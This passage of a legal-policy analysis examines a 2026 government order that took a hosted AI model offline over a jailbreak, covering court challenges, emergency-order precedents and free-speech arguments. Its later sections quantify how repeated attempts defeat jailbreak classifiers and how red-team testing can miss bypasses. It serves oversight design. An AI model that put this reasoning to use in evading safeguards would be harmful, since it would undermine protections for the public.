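Anthropic won a constitutional case against the Pentagon on August 27, when Judge Rita Lin ruled that the supply-chain-risk designation illegally punished the company for its criticism (Huamani 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). She found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model. But in September a divided D.C. Circuit panel upheld the parallel designation on national security grounds (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). If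 an export order were challenged in Washington, an appeal would go to the same court.

According to Fortune (2026), Justice Department lawyers argued before Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon's ability to evaluate them is limited. The government could make the same argument in a dispute about a shutdown. The difficulty is real, but it applies to every frontier model, so a judge who accepted it as sufficient evidence would let officials restrict any of them.

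A company could also disobey the order and contest the penalty at the formal hearing Commerce must hold before imposing a civil fine under ECRA. Few executives would take that risk, since a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

Anthropic did not challenge the June order in court. After a customer sued, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company was "grateful to the administration" for trying to resolve the situation quickly, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

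The customer was Legion, which makes software for litigators and employs Canadian developers in Canada. It sued in Washington on June 23, 11 days after the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under ECRA and IEEPA. Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion described its harm as "immediate, irreparable and existential". A judge will grant a temporary injunction only if the harm is irreparable, meaning that a later victory could not undo it.

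Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued. Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims by July 7, according to *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026). The court never decided whether access to a hosted model is an export.

Courts usually dismiss a case once the disputed order is gone, but they make an exception for disputes that end too quickly to be litigated and are likely to recur between the same parties. Legion could have tried to use this exception. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, had said he was suing because the order set a dangerous precedent. But a start-up has little reason to keep paying lawyers over an order that no longer affects it. Congress could solve this problem by letting a court rule on an emergency order's legality after the order has ended.

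### When the government may act before a hearing

The Constitution normally requires some kind of hearing before the government takes away a significant property interest. The U.S. Supreme Court explained the exception for emergencies in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Recl. Assn* (1981). The case concerned a federal law that required officials to stop a surface mine at once if a violation created an imminent danger. Congress had in mind the 1972 flood at Buffalo Creek, West Virginia, where a mining-waste dam collapsed and killed 124 people.

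A lower court had blocked these orders. It found the criteria too subjective, noting that inspectors had issued three orders against one company that were later overturned, and that the company had lost a significant amount of money. It also wanted officials to answer requests for temporary relief within 24 hours instead of the five days the law allowed.

The Supreme Court disagreed on both points. It held that protecting public health and safety can justify acting first, and that the law's definition of danger was specific enough. It saw the overturned orders as evidence that the review procedure worked.

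*Hodel* would help the government defend a well-written emergency AI law. It is less helpful in defending the June letter, because the mining law in that case, found in Title 30 of the U.S. Code, had protections that the letter lacked.

| Protection | Mining order | June 12 order |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Nature of the violation and the part of the mine affected | A category of danger, without facts |
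| Way to end it | The order states the necessary repair | Licence application, with denial presumed |
| First answer to an objection | Five days | No deadline |
| Who can ask for review | The company and anyone else harmed | No review procedure |
| Expiry | 30 days, unless officials hold a public hearing at or near the site | None |

To reopen within five days, the mining company must show under the U.S. Code that it will probably win its challenge and that reopening would not endanger the public. The U.S. Code's *Review by Secretary* also gives other affected people the right to seek review. That right would be especially useful for AI, because a developer that depends on the government's goodwill may not want to challenge an order.

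However, the mining law's test is easier to apply than any current test for AI. The test is whether a reasonable person would accept the danger while repairs are made. An inspector can look at a cracked dam and judge the danger, but people who had seen the same report about Fable 5 disagreed about whether there was an emergency.

### The free-speech argument

People use AI models to read and write about politics, medicine and law. An order that takes a model offline stops all of this use because some of the model's answers might be dangerous, and it does so before a judge has ruled. American courts are suspicious of such prior restraints, which prevent speech instead of punishing it afterwards. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects text that people create with a model, and they regard limits on API access as a form of prior restraint by an agency.

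A challenger would probably cite *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about an encryption program whose author needed a government licence to publish it. A federal judge held that its source code was speech. An appeals panel agreed but did not extend this to object code, which instructs machines rather than people. The appeals court then withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, and the dispute ended without a binding precedent. Mark and Scher conclude that model weights probably have no speech protection of their own, so users would have a stronger claim based on losing access to the model's answers.

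The government's best reply is that it is restricting what a model does, regardless of the ideas it expresses. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close a bookstore used for prostitution, even though the closure also stopped book sales. The comparison is imperfect because the prostitution was unrelated to the books, while a model's dangerous output is itself text. *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) is a closer precedent. A federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because of what the program could do.

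The government could also cite the Supreme Court's 2025 decision upholding a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The justices accepted Congress's concern about data collection from the app's about 170 million American users, a reason unrelated to what people said there. But Congress had debated the issue at length and given the company 270 days to find a buyer, so the ruling offers limited support for a letter written in one day.

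The free-speech argument is therefore weak against a filter that blocks working attack programs, and much stronger against an indefinite withdrawal when a filter might be enough. It would be strongest if officials wanted to change a model's political answers. The user in Paris from the earlier example could not make this argument, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign citizens outside American territory have no rights under the US Constitution.

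Good procedure can make a restriction easier to defend. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to act within a short, fixed period and to get a prompt court decision. Mark and Scher expect similar safeguards to help an approval system for AI survive a constitutional challenge.

### Review before or after the order takes effect

Perez uses an escalator to illustrate the two ways a stop can go wrong. In February 2026 a man became trapped in one at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the stop button, and he later died. But anyone can press the button for no reason, and the sudden stop can injure people.

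Requiring a judge's approval before an order takes effect risks the failure in Somerville, because the model keeps running while the judge considers the evidence. If the judge reviews the order afterwards instead, users may lose a safe model until the judge corrects the mistake.

The hypothetical jailbreak used earlier to compare partial measures can also show how much harm each error might do. Withdrawing the model costs $50 million a day. If the danger is real, the chance of a serious attack is 1 per cent a day. Suppose a judge takes five days and always reaches the right answer. Withdrawing the model before the ruling costs $250 million, whether or not officials are right about the danger. Waiting for the ruling does no harm if they are wrong, but if they are right, there is about a 4.9 per cent chance of an attack before the judge rules.

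| Damage from an attack | Average cost of waiting if the danger is real | How likely the danger must be for acting first to be worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $49 million | Never worthwhile |
| $10 billion | $490 million | 51 per cent |
| $50 billion | $2.45 billion | 10 per cent |

On these numbers, immediate orders work better for severe dangers, and requiring a judge's approval first works better for moderate ones. Under either design, cutting the judge's decision time from five days to one would reduce the average loss by about four-fifths.

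American judges can already grant a temporary restraining order the same day it is requested, sometimes without hearing the other side, and the order lasts up to 14 days unless the judge extends it. A jailbreak case is harder for a judge because the dispute is technical and some of the evidence may be secret.

Surveillance law offers a useful compromise. In an emergency, the US Attorney General can authorize national security surveillance immediately but must apply to a special court within seven days. An AI law could similarly let a secretary take a model offline at once, with the order lapsing unless the government brings its evidence to a judge within, say, three days. The government would have to start the case, whereas California's proposal leaves that to the developer.

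Such a court could end up approving orders with little scrutiny. The surveillance court has approved the great majority of requests and usually hears only the government's side. An AI court should therefore hear from the company's lawyers, who could be given security clearances if necessary, and have its own technical adviser.

### How good a fix has to be

Many security experts think no developer can currently make a model impossible to jailbreak. An order that lasts until the safeguards are perfect may therefore never end. Officials need to decide how often a safeguard may fail and how the developer should prove that the safeguard meets that limit.

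A classifier that blocks 99 per cent of attempts sounds nearly perfect, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has the same chance of success and the attempts are independent:

**Chance of at least one success = 1 − (share blocked)^(number of attempts)**

For 100 attempts this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent.

| Share of attempts blocked | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
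|---|---|---|---|
| 99 per cent | 10 per cent | 63 per cent | Almost certain |
| 99.9 per cent | 1 per cent | 10 per cent | 63 per cent |
| 99.99 per cent | 0.1 per cent | 1 per cent | 10 per cent |

A developer can also limit the number of attempts. If it closed an account after five blocked requests, and its classifier blocked 99 per cent of harmful requests, an attacker would have about a 5 per cent chance of getting one through on each account. Determined attackers would open new accounts, but that takes more time and gives the developer more chances to notice them.

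Testing has a similar limitation. Suppose testers try to bypass a new classifier 300 times and never succeed. If its true failure rate were 1 per cent, they would still have about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures. The test therefore shows only that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. To show that it is below 0.1 per cent with the same confidence, testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure.

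A classifier that fails 0.2 per cent of the time has about a 55 per cent chance of passing all 300 tests, but an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have about an 86 per cent chance of getting past it at least once. An order's standard should therefore specify how many attempts by a determined attacker the safeguards must withstand, as well as the share of single requests they must block.

### Why real attempts are not independent

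The 63 per cent figure may be too high, because the classifier may give the same answer each time an attacker repeats a blocked request. If 1 per cent of attackers know a trick that always works, the rest always fail, and all make the same number of attempts, the classifier blocks 99 per cent of requests and only 1 per cent of attackers get through, however often they try. But attackers also learn from refusals and share what works, and once someone posts the trick online, every attacker can use it.

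Tests have the same problem. If the 300 tests are 30 versions of each of 10 techniques, and success depends entirely on the technique, testers have made only 10 independent observations. If none of them succeeds, testers can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 26 per cent of such techniques would work. Even that assumes the 10 techniques are a fair sample of what attackers will try.

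Anthropic's 99 per cent figure covers only Amazon's technique, so it is good evidence that the company fixed the reported fault but weak evidence about bypasses nobody has found yet. Before lifting an order, officials should ask for tests of many different techniques, by outsiders who can change their approach after each refusal. The tests should also include harmless requests, because a classifier that blocked everything would pass every security test.

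### Comparing the model with its rivals

A failure rate alone does not show whether keeping a model offline makes anyone safer. If an attacker can get the same help just as easily from another public model, withdrawing only one mostly inconveniences its ordinary users. Anthropic made this argument about Amazon's technique. To check it, testers should give the repaired model and its main rivals the same tasks and compare how much each helps.

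If officials relied only on comparison, every developer could excuse a weak safeguard by pointing to someone else's. A successful bypass of the most capable model may also reveal more than a bypass of its rivals could. An official should therefore ask what an attacker could do with the repaired model that he could not do with the others. If he could do very little more, the official should lift the order or, if the shared danger is severe enough, restrict the other models too.

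### Expiry, renewal and published reasons

When an order has no end date, the company has to prove that its model is safe before the order is lifted. An expiry date shifts the burden to the government, which must prove that the danger remains. This matters because neither side can prove much quickly. A model can pass three hundred tests and still be unsafe, and a single successful bypass is not enough to establish that it is dangerous.

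How long an order should last depends on how long testing takes. A few days may be enough to check a single technique, and a month would allow for broader tests. The government should be able to renew an order only on evidence gathered since it issued the last one, such as failed tests of the repaired model or new reports of misuse. The FRONTIER Act has a similar rule for final orders.

An order that expires automatically could let a dangerous model return because officials missed a deadline or because its developer delayed the tests until the order ran out. The law could pause the order's time limit while a company refuses access to testers. It could also automatically replace an expired withdrawal with a milder restriction for a few days, such as access for vetted users only, so that a missed deadline would not immediately reopen the model to everyone.

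A short order, such as one that expires after ten days, will often end before a judge can decide whether it was lawful. A law with automatic expiry therefore has a particular need for a provision that lets such cases continue after the order ends.

Published reasons would help customers, competitors and judges. Just Security urged the Commerce Department to explain the threat behind the June order, what Anthropic had to do about it, and whether other models might have the same weakness. Officials could have explained all of this without publishing the jailbreak. They could also show a judge the full evidence while keeping the exact test prompts secret, so that a developer could not simply train its classifier to pass them.

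Officials should also publish the decision to lift an order and any conditions. The terms of Anthropic's commitments are still undisclosed, so a hospital deciding whether to rely on Fable 5 cannot tell what might cause the government to take it away again.
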